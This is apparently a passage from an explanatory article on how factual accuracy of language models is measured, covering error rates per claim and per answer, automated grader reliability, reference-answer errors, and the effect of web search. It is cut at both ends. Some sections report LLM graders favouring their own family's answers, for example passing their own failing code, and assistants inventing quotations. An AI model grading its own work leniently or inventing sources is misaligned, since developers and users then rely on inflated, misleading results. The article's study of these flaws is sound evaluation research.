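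Song and colleagues set *K* separately for each kind of question, at the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers. It ranged from 11 for a set of ordinary ChatGPT conversations to 32 for a set that asks for detailed explanations. This is fairer than using one value for every kind of question, but it makes each model's score depend on how many claims the others make. If a researcher added several models that make many claims, *K* would rise and the scores of concise models would fall, even if their answers stayed the same.

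Longer answers can score higher on VeriScore. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 wrote 16 sentences per answer on average and scored 56.0 out of 100, while the November version wrote about 9 and scored 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to the shorter answers, but acknowledge that it is debatable whether longer answers should always score higher.

Wan and colleagues replace *K* with the number of claims that human annotators found in each answer, and lower the score if the number of supported claims differs from that number. This removes the reward for writing more, but it also removes most of the test of completeness, because an answer consisting of one correct claim now gets full marks.

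### Measuring what an answer leaves out

A better test of completeness needs a list of the facts that an answer could have included. FactRBench, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues published with VeriFact, has such lists for 1,096 questions. For 447 questions from Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, the facts come from popular human answers. For the other 649, they come from four language models' answers, after VeriFact removes unsupported claims. Recall is the share of the listed facts that an answer includes.

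One question in FactRBench is why English is not the official language of the United States. Llama 3.1 70B replied that the country has no official language at the federal level, but didn't explain why. The reply had 100% precision and 34% recall. FactRBench checks answers against stored web pages, so its results are repeatable, but the pages don't reflect later changes. In March 2025 President Trump declared English the official language by executive order, so the same reply would now be wrong.

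Recall depends heavily on who wrote the reference answers. GPT-4o included 77% of the listed facts on questions where the lists came from models, but only 17% on the Reddit questions. GPT-4o supplied some of the models' facts, which inflates the 77%. But Qwen2.5-32B supplied none and shows a similar drop, from 63% to 17%. Several people answering on Reddit will mention many different things, and a good answer doesn't need all of them, so a recall of 17% doesn't mean that 83% of the essential facts were missing.

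Developers can also correct for length directly. On HealthBench, an OpenAI test that grades health answers against checklists, longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) therefore includes scores with a penalty of 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and a matching bonus for shorter answers. OpenAI estimated the penalty by running several of its models at different levels of wordiness. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scores 64.2 and GPT-5 scores 63.1. GPT-5.1's answers were 45% longer, and after the adjustment it scores 50.9 to GPT-5's 57.7. The adjusted score is not necessarily fairer, because the penalty is the same whether the extra text is padding or a useful warning.

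### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A low error rate per claim can still mean that many answers contain an error. If each claim has a probability *e* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one error among *n* claims is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If errors are independent and 1% of claims are wrong, about 10% of 10-claim answers and 39% of 50-claim answers contain at least one error. However, errors tend to cluster, which lowers the share of flawed answers. At the same error rate, 50-claim answers average half an error each, so half of them would be flawed if every flawed answer contained exactly one error, but only 10% would be if every flawed answer contained five.

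Adding ten easy, correct claims to an answer with one error in ten claims halves its error rate per claim, from 10% to 5%. It does not change the error rate per answer, because the answer still contains the error. The rate per answer, like an all-pass standard, is instead biased against long answers.

OpenAI has published both rates for several models. In its system cards it often calls the errors hallucinations, but the grader, a language model with web access, looks for factual errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, gives these figures:

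| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3 is slightly better than GPT-4o per claim but slightly worse per answer, so the ranking depends on the unit. GPT-5 Thinking made about 7.5 claims per answer. If errors were independent, a 4.5% error rate per claim would put at least one error in about 29% of its answers. The 4.8% in the table is much lower mainly because it covers only major errors.

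The news site AIgazine gives later figures, which it attributes to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong and made a major error in 5.8% of answers, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. These figures don't form a trend with those in the 2025 chart because the test has probably changed, perhaps with different questions or a grader that splits answers into more claims. GPT-5 Thinking's error rate per claim is three quarters lower than in that chart, but its rate per answer is one and a half times as high.

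The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, shows the two rates diverging more clearly. OpenAI tested the model on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers had an error only 3% less often, because they contained more claims.

Assume that the 23% means 23% fewer wrong claims, and that GPT-5.4 makes 20 claims per answer and gets 2% of them wrong. With independent errors, 33.2% of its answers would contain an error. At GPT-5.5's lower error rate of 1.54%, the share would fall to 26.7% if its answers still had 20 claims. If they had 25 claims, it would be 32.2%, which is only 3% lower than GPT-5.4's. (Taken literally, "23% more likely to be correct" would mean that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were right, which is possible on such difficult conversations.)

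OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests of the August 2026 ChatGPT update on three sets of difficult questions: fact-heavy conversations, user-flagged conversations, and high-stakes medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI measured errors per claim and per answer on all three. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on each set. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were more than 60% lower on high-stakes questions and about 30% lower on the others. Because OpenAI chose questions likely to cause errors, even the absolute error rates would not show how often ordinary users see a mistake.

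OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, goes back to measuring errors only in flagged conversations. It reports the share of answers with any error, but no longer the share of claims that are wrong. OpenAI says Astra makes "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives the rates only in a chart. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complain in Fortune (2026) that the card doesn't always explain its evaluations properly.

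The Astra card adds a useful measure of how often the model repeats the specific error that the user had flagged. The grader looks for one known mistake, so the result doesn't depend on how anyone splits the answer into claims, and padding the answer can't lower the error rate. This measure can't detect new errors, so OpenAI still needs the broader count.

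## How far can automated graders and reference answers be trusted?

An automated grader makes mistakes, which affect the scores it produces. To measure these mistakes, researchers compare the grader's marks with human marks on the same sample of answers. **Sensitivity** is the share of good answers that the grader passes. **Specificity** is the share of bad answers that it rejects.

### A grader that misses half the bad answers

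Cheng and colleagues checked their graders for FACTS Grounding, the test of answers based on a supplied document, on 320 responses that people had marked. A response counted as grounded only if the document supported every claim that needed support. One of the two graders they chose was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a revised set of instructions. Its published rates imply these counts:

| Human verdict | Grader passed | Grader failed | Total |
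|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 210 | 42 | 252 |
| Not grounded | 35 | 33 | 68 |
| Total | 245 | 75 | 320 |

The grader passed 210 of the 252 good responses (83% sensitivity) and failed 33 of the 68 bad ones (49% specificity). It passed 77% of all responses, close to the 79% that were good, but only because the 42 good responses it failed roughly cancelled out the 35 bad ones it passed.

Accuracy alone is also misleading. The grader agreed with people on 76% of responses, but a program that passed every response would have agreed on 79%. Gemini 1.5 Pro with the older instructions had the highest accuracy of the graders tested, 81%, but caught only 10 of the 68 bad responses.

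The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried seven sets of instructions on each of three graders for the first version of the benchmark. With a template based on SimpleQA's, GPT-4o was right 84% of the time but passed 98% of the ungrounded responses. Another template lowered its accuracy to 81% but reduced the share of ungrounded responses it passed to 32%.

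Both teams therefore chose graders by macro-F1, which averages one F1 score for passing good responses and another for catching bad ones. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for a simpler measure, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A grader that passes every response scores 50% on that measure. The two graders Cheng and colleagues chose, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, score 66% and 70%.

Graders did better at spotting errors in FACTS Multimodal, where the questions are about images and the grader gets a list of facts written by people. The grader caught 78% of responses that contained a contradiction and passed 82% of those that didn't. Comparing an answer with a short list is probably easier than searching a long document for support for every claim.

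### How these errors distort scores

If a grader's error rates are the same for every model, the score it reports is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

With Gemini 2.5 Flash's rates, a model whose responses are grounded 95% of the time would score about 82%, and one at 60% would score about 71%, so a real gap of 35 points shrinks to 11. The true difference is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's *J*, which is 0.32 here. *J* is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

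This grader would overrate models with a true pass rate below about 76% and underrate those above it. The sample's true rate, 79%, happens to be near that point, which is why the overall pass rate looked right.

FACTS Grounding averages the scores from its two graders. GPT-5 is stricter: it passed 183 of the 252 good responses (73%) and caught 46 of the 68 bad ones (68%). At the two graders' average rates, true scores of 95% and 60% would appear as 76% and 64%, so a 35-point gap would still shrink to 13 points. Averaging reduces the influence of one grader's quirks, but it doesn't restore the full gap between true scores.

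The assumption of constant error rates looks doubtful for this benchmark. Even a model with no grounded responses would score 42% at the average rates, but o4-mini's published score is 29%. A separate check that fails evasive responses may account for some of the difference.

### Correcting the scores

Rearranging the equation gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

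Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models. For an observed rate of 70.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rates give

(0.706 + 0.485 − 1) / (0.833 + 0.485 − 1) = 0.191 / 0.318 = 60%.

The formula still works if the proportion of good answers in the new set differs from that in the sample people marked, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

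However, dividing by a small number magnifies any uncertainty. Gemini 2.5 Flash's specificity was estimated from only 68 bad responses, so the true specificity could plausibly be from 37% to 60%. Over that range, the corrected rate in the example runs from 37% to 71%.

Marking more answers by hand narrows the confidence interval. Lee and colleagues consider a grader that passes 90% of good answers, catches 70% of bad ones, and gives a pass rate of 30%. Making the interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 human-marked answers, even if the grader marks an unlimited number. They suggest starting with about ten good and ten bad answers, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

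A larger sample doesn't help if the grader's error rates differ between models, which can happen if one model's mistakes are harder to spot. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a severe example. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and the estimates came out like this:

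| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw grades put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake much larger. Correcting them with separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

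PPI++, the only method in the table that put the right model ahead, starts from the human marks for each model and uses the grader only to adjust them:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + *λ* × (grader's pass rate on all answers − grader's pass rate on the sample).

Suppose people pass 70% of a sample, and the grader passes 80% of the same sample and 84% of all the answers. If *λ* is 0.5, the estimate is 70 + 0.5 × (84 − 80) = 72%. The method makes *λ* smaller when the grader is poor, so a poor grader has little influence, but the method still overstated Gemma's lead threefold.

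Biology was the worse of the two subjects Fiedler examined in detail. In mathematics, the models were almost equal and *J* was moderate for both, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead of 9 points. For comparing closely matched models, Fiedler's advice on reporting is more useful than any of the formulas. Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when *J* is low or differs between models.

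### Short answers that confuse graders

Graders make fewer mistakes when they only have to compare a short answer with a reference, but some replies still cause trouble. To find them, Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA grader mark each reply ten times, with a setting that makes its output more random. They then read the replies whose grades varied most and found four recurring patterns:

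| Pattern | Question | Reference answer | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra information, or a correction to the question | Who was governor of Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949? | Sri Prakasa | Sri Prakasa, who served until May 1950 |
| Nearly the right number | How many stars could Annie Jump Cannon classify per hour by 1913? | 200 | 180 |
| Claim that the information can't be found | What is the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, born in 1988? | Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo | No such player appears in the main databases |
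| Soft refusal | How many years did Burt work in his department in the series *Severance*? | 7 | The series doesn't give an exact number |

The first two cause disagreement about whether the answer is right, and the last two cause disagreement about whether the model has answered at all. This second question matters for any score that penalises errors. For example, the reply about *Severance* could count as an abstention or as a false claim that the series never gives the number.

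Their rule about ignoring extra material and their accepted ranges for numbers deal with the first two patterns. For the other two, Haas and colleagues gave the grader more examples of replies to mark "not attempted". For their closed-book questions, Cheng and colleagues added a fourth grade, "unknown", for cases where the grader can't tell whether the reply matches the reference. They averaged three grades for each reply.

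Grading the same reply repeatedly shows only where a grader is inconsistent. If the grader makes the same mistake ten times out of ten, the reply looks easy to grade, so a check against human marks is still necessary.

### When the answer key is wrong

Even a perfect grader gives wrong marks if the reference answer is wrong. While cleaning up SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues looked for questions whose sources conflicted. Of the 1,218 questions left at that stage, they dropped 145 (12%), of which 101 had non-numerical answers and 44 had numerical ones. They also corrected other answers, but don't say how many. Some of the dropped questions were ambiguous and did not have a plainly wrong answer, so 12% is not the error rate of the original answer key. Removing the 145 questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 54.0 to 56.5.

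Errors in the reference answers matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong, and a correct answer never matches a wrong reference. A model that is right half the time loses 2.5 percentage points, while one that is right 98% of the time loses 4.9 and scores 93.1%. Of the 6.9% of the better model's answers that are marked wrong, about 70% are correct. A model that has learned the same mistakes as the reference answers gets credit for them, so it could score higher than a more accurate one.

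Hand-checking has shown that many of a grader's apparent errors come from the labels it is scored against. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that checks claims in scientific reports on two older benchmarks. The program agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time on SciFact and 82.0% on Factcheck-Bench. After people reviewed the disagreements, its estimated accuracy rose to 94.7% and 93.0%, so more than 60% of its apparent mistakes were probably due to wrong labels, ambiguous claims or similar problems. These figures may be too high, because the reviewers looked only at disagreements and would have missed any claim that both the program and the label got wrong.

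Labels can also be incomplete. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reused human explanations of errors in summaries and found that the explanations often left errors out. A model that found one of the missing errors would lose marks for it. The researchers had a language model suggest further errors, and people then decided which were real.

Some graders override the reference answer when it conflicts with their own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that graders often failed to mark according to the replacements. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement matched the grader's own knowledge, which suggests that the graders were able to do the task but relied on that knowledge instead of the reference.

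This could occasionally lead a grader to accept a right answer when the reference answer is wrong, but it also makes the score depend on the grader's training data. Suppose those data end in the summer of 2026, and the reference answer to the saver's question is £20,000. The grader may use the planned limit of £12,000 instead and fail a model that gives the correct figure.

But graders sometimes rely on the information they receive instead of their own judgement. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether graders could tell if a document was still in force when given a record of amendments with some links missing. The gaps made them catch fewer outdated documents, even when they were told only that the record listed no replacement, which was true. A developer therefore can't assume that a grader will always follow the supplied information or always correct it.

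### Do graders favour their own family?

Many benchmarks use a grader made by the same company as one of the models it grades. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than other models' responses, which is one reason FACTS Grounding uses graders from more than one company.

Such favouritism is hard to measure because the favoured answers may really be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) choose between pairs of answers, with no model judging its own answers. At first the Qwen judge looked biased by 16 points, but Qwen's answers were also the most popular with the other judges. A fairer test compares different judges on the same answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 points. Across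 the four families, this difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

This may be partly because judges prefer text they find predictable. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove this preference was the cause. A more basic problem is that the judges picked a different winner 55% of the time when Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers. Benchmarks that grade one answer at a time avoid this ordering problem.

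Automated graders can favour their own output even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether code passed a set of tests, then ran the code to check. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. But it judged 97% of the tests correctly, so this is a ratio between two small error rates. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two of the twelve judges were slightly stricter with their own code.

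On HealthBench, the checklist test of health answers, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. These checklists have no objective verdicts, so each model's grading was compared with the majority vote of a panel of five models. GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than the panel did, while some models, including Llama 4 Maverick, were less lenient with their own answers than with others'. In a separate test of simple writing instructions, such as "no commas", a majority vote of five models reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

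Other studies have found weaker or opposite effects. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, older Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little or no self-preference in grading short answers, but its main definition was strict, counting a case only if a model passed its own answer and every other grader failed it.

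Favouritism is probably a smaller problem for short answers, where a reference leaves the grader less room for judgement. Cheng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only grader for their closed-book questions, and found that a mixed panel with o3 and Grok 4 ranked the models the same way. For long answers marked against a checklist, a lead of two or three points for a model from the grader's own family is weak evidence that the model is better.

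### How reliable are the human labels?

All these checks treat human verdicts as the truth, but people make mistakes too, and different people make different ones. The thesis *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation* (2025) compared experts in seven subjects with crowd workers, people recruited online for small paid tasks. The crowd workers often missed factual errors that the experts found, and tended to prefer answers for superficial qualities such as conciseness.

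Crowd workers can also report errors that aren't there. For *M4FC* (2025), a collection of fact-checked images and claims, researchers recruited 79 people to check details that GPT-4o had extracted from articles, but excluded 33 for failing attention checks. Pairs of the remaining workers judged nearly 14% of the labels for claim dates wrong. When the researchers corrected the whole test set themselves, they found only 0.7% of its labels wrong or partly wrong.

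Experts have trouble with harder material. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports in their own fields. They hid some claims with known answers among the rest, and about four fifths of these contained a planted error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every one would have scored about 80%, although the specialists didn't know the proportion of errors. Their score implies that they missed between a quarter and a half of the planted errors, about the same share as the FACTS graders missed in a different task.

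The specialists did much better when they reviewed a program's verdict and evidence than when they started from nothing. After three rounds with increasingly capable programs, their accuracy reached 90.9%. They usually didn't adopt the program's mistakes. On 13.3% of the hidden claims they kept a correct verdict when the program was wrong, and on 2.8% they switched to its wrong one. The reviewed verdicts became the answer key for a new benchmark, on which Huang and colleagues' program scores best. Earlier rounds of that program helped to shape the key, so its lead may be partly a result of how the key was made. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the updates could tune a benchmark to a program's style, and plan for experts to check it again after enough changes.

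Simpler claims and controlled sources give more consistent labels. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) took 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about Japanese rumours. Three professional annotators used a fixed set of web pages to judge whether each claim was true on a stated date. Two more people relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. These two people were given the passage behind the original verdict, so the test shows that people interpret the same evidence alike but gives little evidence of whether they would have found it themselves.

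Checking claims this carefully cost about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 for an average answer with 11 claims, so developers use automated graders for most of the work. But all six models that Niwa and colleagues tested as graders were worse at checking claims that directly answered the question than at checking background details. This weakness is easy to miss in a single accuracy figure, which mostly reflects the details because only a quarter of the claims were direct answers. An error in the direct answer usually matters more to the person who asked.

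## How much does looking things up improve accuracy, and what errors remain?

Searching should help most with questions like the saver's, which depend on recent news. To measure how much search helps, a tester has to ask the same model the same questions with search switched on and off. Comparing scores from different sets of questions can give a badly wrong estimate of the benefit.

### The same questions, with and without search

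Search makes short questions about obscure facts much easier. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect results on SimpleQA Verified for models with tools such as search, though they don't give a figure. The best closed-book accuracy in their tests was 55.3%. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) quotes scores on the original SimpleQA of 90% for a search version of GPT-4o and 95.1% for GPT-5 with search. In Kalai and colleagues' closed-book experiment, GPT-5 got 49% of the same questions right. The benchmark itself has an estimated error rate of about 3%, so 95.1% is close to the highest score a model could get.

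SimpleQA is an easy test of searching, though. Its question writers had to link each question to web pages that give the answer, so a suitable page almost always exists. The questions and reference answers are also public, so a search could find the answer key.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) used questions that no model could have seen in training. Their paper, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, is the full study behind the February trial of six chatbots on BBC news. Each day for 14 days, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option questions from the latest reports of each of six regional BBC services, 2,100 in all. With search, the chatbots got 88.1% right on average, from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

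The main test without search covered only the 350 English questions from the US and Canada service. Accuracy was 51% to 61% without search and 89% to 97% with it, except for GPT-4o mini, which scored 74.3% with search. Grok 4 gained the most from search, 46 points, and GPT-5 the least, 31 points.

Guessing makes these gains look smaller than they are, because a random choice among five options is right 20% of the time. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its score is *k* + 0.2 × (1 − *k*), so

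*k* = (score − 0.2) / 0.8.

Grok 4's scores of 51% and 97% then become about 39% and 96%, a gain of 57 points. The correction is rough, because a model that knows the background to a story can guess better than at random.

Search helps less when the right page is hard to find or the question takes several steps. On the BBC's Hindi questions, search raised GPT-5's accuracy by only about 15 points. When Cheng and colleagues tested earlier Gemini models on two-step questions, such as where Yoko Ono's spouse was born, search raised accuracy from 30% to just 38%.

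| Questions | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 | 49% | 95% |
| Same-day news, US and Canada | Grok 4 | 51% | 97% |
| Same-day news, US and Canada | GPT-5 | 58% | 89% |
| Same-day news, Hindi | GPT-5 | about 60% | 75% |
| Two-step questions from Wikipedia | Earlier Gemini models | 30% | 38% |

The SimpleQA row combines results from two sources, which may have used different settings.

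### What the FACTS scores can't measure

These are some of the FACTS suite's results from December 2025 for answering from memory, with search and from a supplied document:

| Model | From memory | With search | From a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |
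| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |

Claude 4.5 Opus scored 43 points higher with search than without it, but the two tests use different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how much search helped. For the 2,104 closed-book questions, Cheng and colleagues kept only those that five open models had all failed to answer from memory. For the 1,884 search questions, they removed any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Many of the remaining questions need several searches, such as one asking for the earliest film by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*).

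Subtracting the memory score from the search score can be misleading, as it is for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model scored 30.7% on the memory questions and 60.0% on the search questions, a difference of 29 points. But the search set included only questions it had failed without search, so its gain on those questions was about 60 points. That figure is too high as a general estimate, because the filter selected questions on which this model had the most to gain.

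The scores are more useful for comparing models within each test. The 15 models scored from 15.8% to 76.4% from memory, and in a narrower range, from 60.0% to 83.8%, with search. GPT-5 mini scored far lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory but higher with search. More searching didn't necessarily help. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score with an average of 3.4 searches per question, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.7 and scored 67.3%.

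Models with search also differ in how often they abstain. Claude 4.5 Opus declined to answer 16.9% of the search questions and got about 10% wrong. Gemini 3 Pro declined only 4.4% and got about 12% wrong, so its higher accuracy came from attempting more questions.

Scores had risen slightly by March 2026. Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest* that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then led both tests, scoring 85.6% with search and 78.9% from memory.

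### When search helps and when it hurts

A simple formula explains why the benefit varies so much. Let *r* be the chance that the search finds the right source, *a* the model's accuracy when it does, and *b* its accuracy when it doesn't. Then

accuracy = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*.

Suppose a model finds the right source for 80% of questions and answers 95% of those correctly, but only 30% of the others. Its accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 82%. Finding the right source for 90% of questions, while misreading sources as often as before, would raise its accuracy to 88.5%. That is a larger improvement than it would get from never misreading a source, which would raise its accuracy to 86%.

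The accuracy after a failed search, *b*, can be lower than the model's closed-book accuracy, because a wrong source can mislead it. A model that finds only Tomlinson's column on the planned ISA limit may answer £12,000, even if it would have given the right figure or abstained without searching. If *c* is the model's closed-book accuracy, search helps only when

*r* > (*c* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

With the figures above, searching improves accuracy for a model that answers half the questions correctly without it if the search finds the right source more than 31% of the time. For a model that answers 90% correctly without searching, the threshold is 92%. This may be why Wikipedia passages lowered GPT-4's score on the Olympic questions in TDBench. A model can avoid some of this harm by searching only when its confidence is low or by ignoring poor results.

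### What went wrong in the news audit

The chatbots in the news audit gave 1,497 wrong answers out of 12,600. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort these by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| Used a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Found the answer but gave it in the wrong form | 9.2% |
| Overrode the source with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
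| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
| Misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or used outdated information | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

Failures to find the right source (the first two rows) make up 71.5% of the errors, or 8.5% of all answers. If those answers had been right, average accuracy would have been 96.6% instead of 88.1%. The shares are approximate because all three models agreed on the cause for only 54.5% of the errors, and nobody has checked their labels against human judgements.

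Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, GPT-5 used an English-language industry website and answered 10%, but the figure in the BBC Hindi report was 7%. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet when answering Hindi questions.

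The chatbots wrote and reasoned well in Hindi, so language comprehension doesn't seem to be the problem. Some of the gap may come from the design of the test. Suzgun and colleagues sent all the questions from servers in the United States, where search engines may favour English pages. BBC Hindi also publishes more local, transport and education stories, and questions about these were harder in every language.

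### Conflicting and outdated sources

Some of these errors are disagreements between sources. The reference answer always came from a single BBC article, even when other outlets reported something else. For example, the BBC reported that Bad Bunny performed at the Super Bowl for an audience of 125 million. Gemini 3 Pro found reports of 135 million for his half-time show, another figure of 128.2 million, and evidence that about 125 million was the average for the whole game. It answered 135 million and was marked wrong, although the BBC's figure may not have been the best one.

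Other conflicts have a clear explanation that the chatbot missed. Asked about the budget of the Canadian series *Heated Rivalry*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet found two reports of less than C$5 million per episode and one of about $3.6 million. It chose C$3.6 million because that figure seemed more specific and matched one of the options. But according to the BBC's article, US$3.6 million and C$5 million are the same amount, so Claude probably confused the currencies.

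These examples suggest that a grader who wants to test how well a model searches should either accept any well-supported figure or name the source in the question. They don't show how often sources conflict.

Outdated information was a much more visible problem in an earlier study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. When they asked who the Pope was, some replies named Francis, who had died in April. Copilot named him as Pope and gave the date of his death in the same reply. It also relied on a 2006 article when it told a BBC journalist that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

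In the news audit, only 1.8% of errors fell into the category for dates and outdated information. Suzgun and colleagues think this understates the problem, because many mistakes about dates ended up in the category for related sources with different details.

### Full answers instead of options

A chatbot can calculate the wrong figure and still answer a multiple-choice question correctly. One question in the news audit asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia in 2023. GPT-5 found the number of licences, 357,053, but divided it by the 2019 population and made an arithmetic error, getting 6.05 per 100 people when that division gives 6.96. It then chose the closest option, 6,240 per 100,000 (6.24 per 100), which was correct.

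Suzgun and colleagues measured the effect by asking one day's questions in April 2026 with and without answer options. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without them, a loss of 16 to 17 points. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 11 points and GPT-4o mini about 22, but the ranking stayed the same. Random guessing explains only about 3 points of the average loss, according to the formula for *k*. The rest probably arises because options let a chatbot rule out wrong answers or correct an approximate one.

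Ordinary users also get whole replies, which can contain errors beyond the main fact. The EBU study assessed these. Journalists rated 2,709 replies to 30 common news questions and found that 45% had at least one significant problem:

- 31% had a significant problem with sources, such as a missing source or one that didn't support the claim.
- 20% had a significant problem with accuracy.
- 14% lacked important context.

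Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its replies, mostly with sources, while the other three assistants had them in 30% to 37% of theirs. All four had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of replies. Of the replies that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them, including invented quotations. The assistants refused to answer only 0.5% of questions.

The 45% figure could therefore include true answers with poor links, so it is not an error rate like the news audit's. The prompts also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have made it harder to find a suitable source. The journalists worked for the broadcasters, which want AI companies to cite their reporting more prominently.

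The study partly repeated a BBC test from December 2024. For BBC questions, the share of replies with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, although most of the assistants in the earlier round were paid versions and those in the later round were free. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%, a drop that could be chance because the two rounds had only 362 and 237 replies. The EBU figures show no improvement in accuracy for ChatGPT or Perplexity. All these assistants have since changed, so the percentages are a poor guide to the versions of late 2026.

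### Searching with a false premise

Search often helps with questions about things that don't exist, but it is less reliable when a question gets one detail of a real event wrong, since many pages will seem to match.

Suzgun and colleagues tested this by altering details in 100 questions about American and Canadian news and adding a sixth option, such as "insufficient information to answer". In one question, they gave the age at which "Jesse Jackson Jr." had died and asked for his birth name, although the man who had died was his father. GPT-5 gave the son's birth name without mentioning that he was alive.

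The four chatbots in this test had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions. With false premises, they scored 19% to 70%. The table compares these scores with how often each chatbot pointed out or corrected the mistake in its reasoning, using figures that Stanford HAI also summarises:

| Chatbot | Spotted the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
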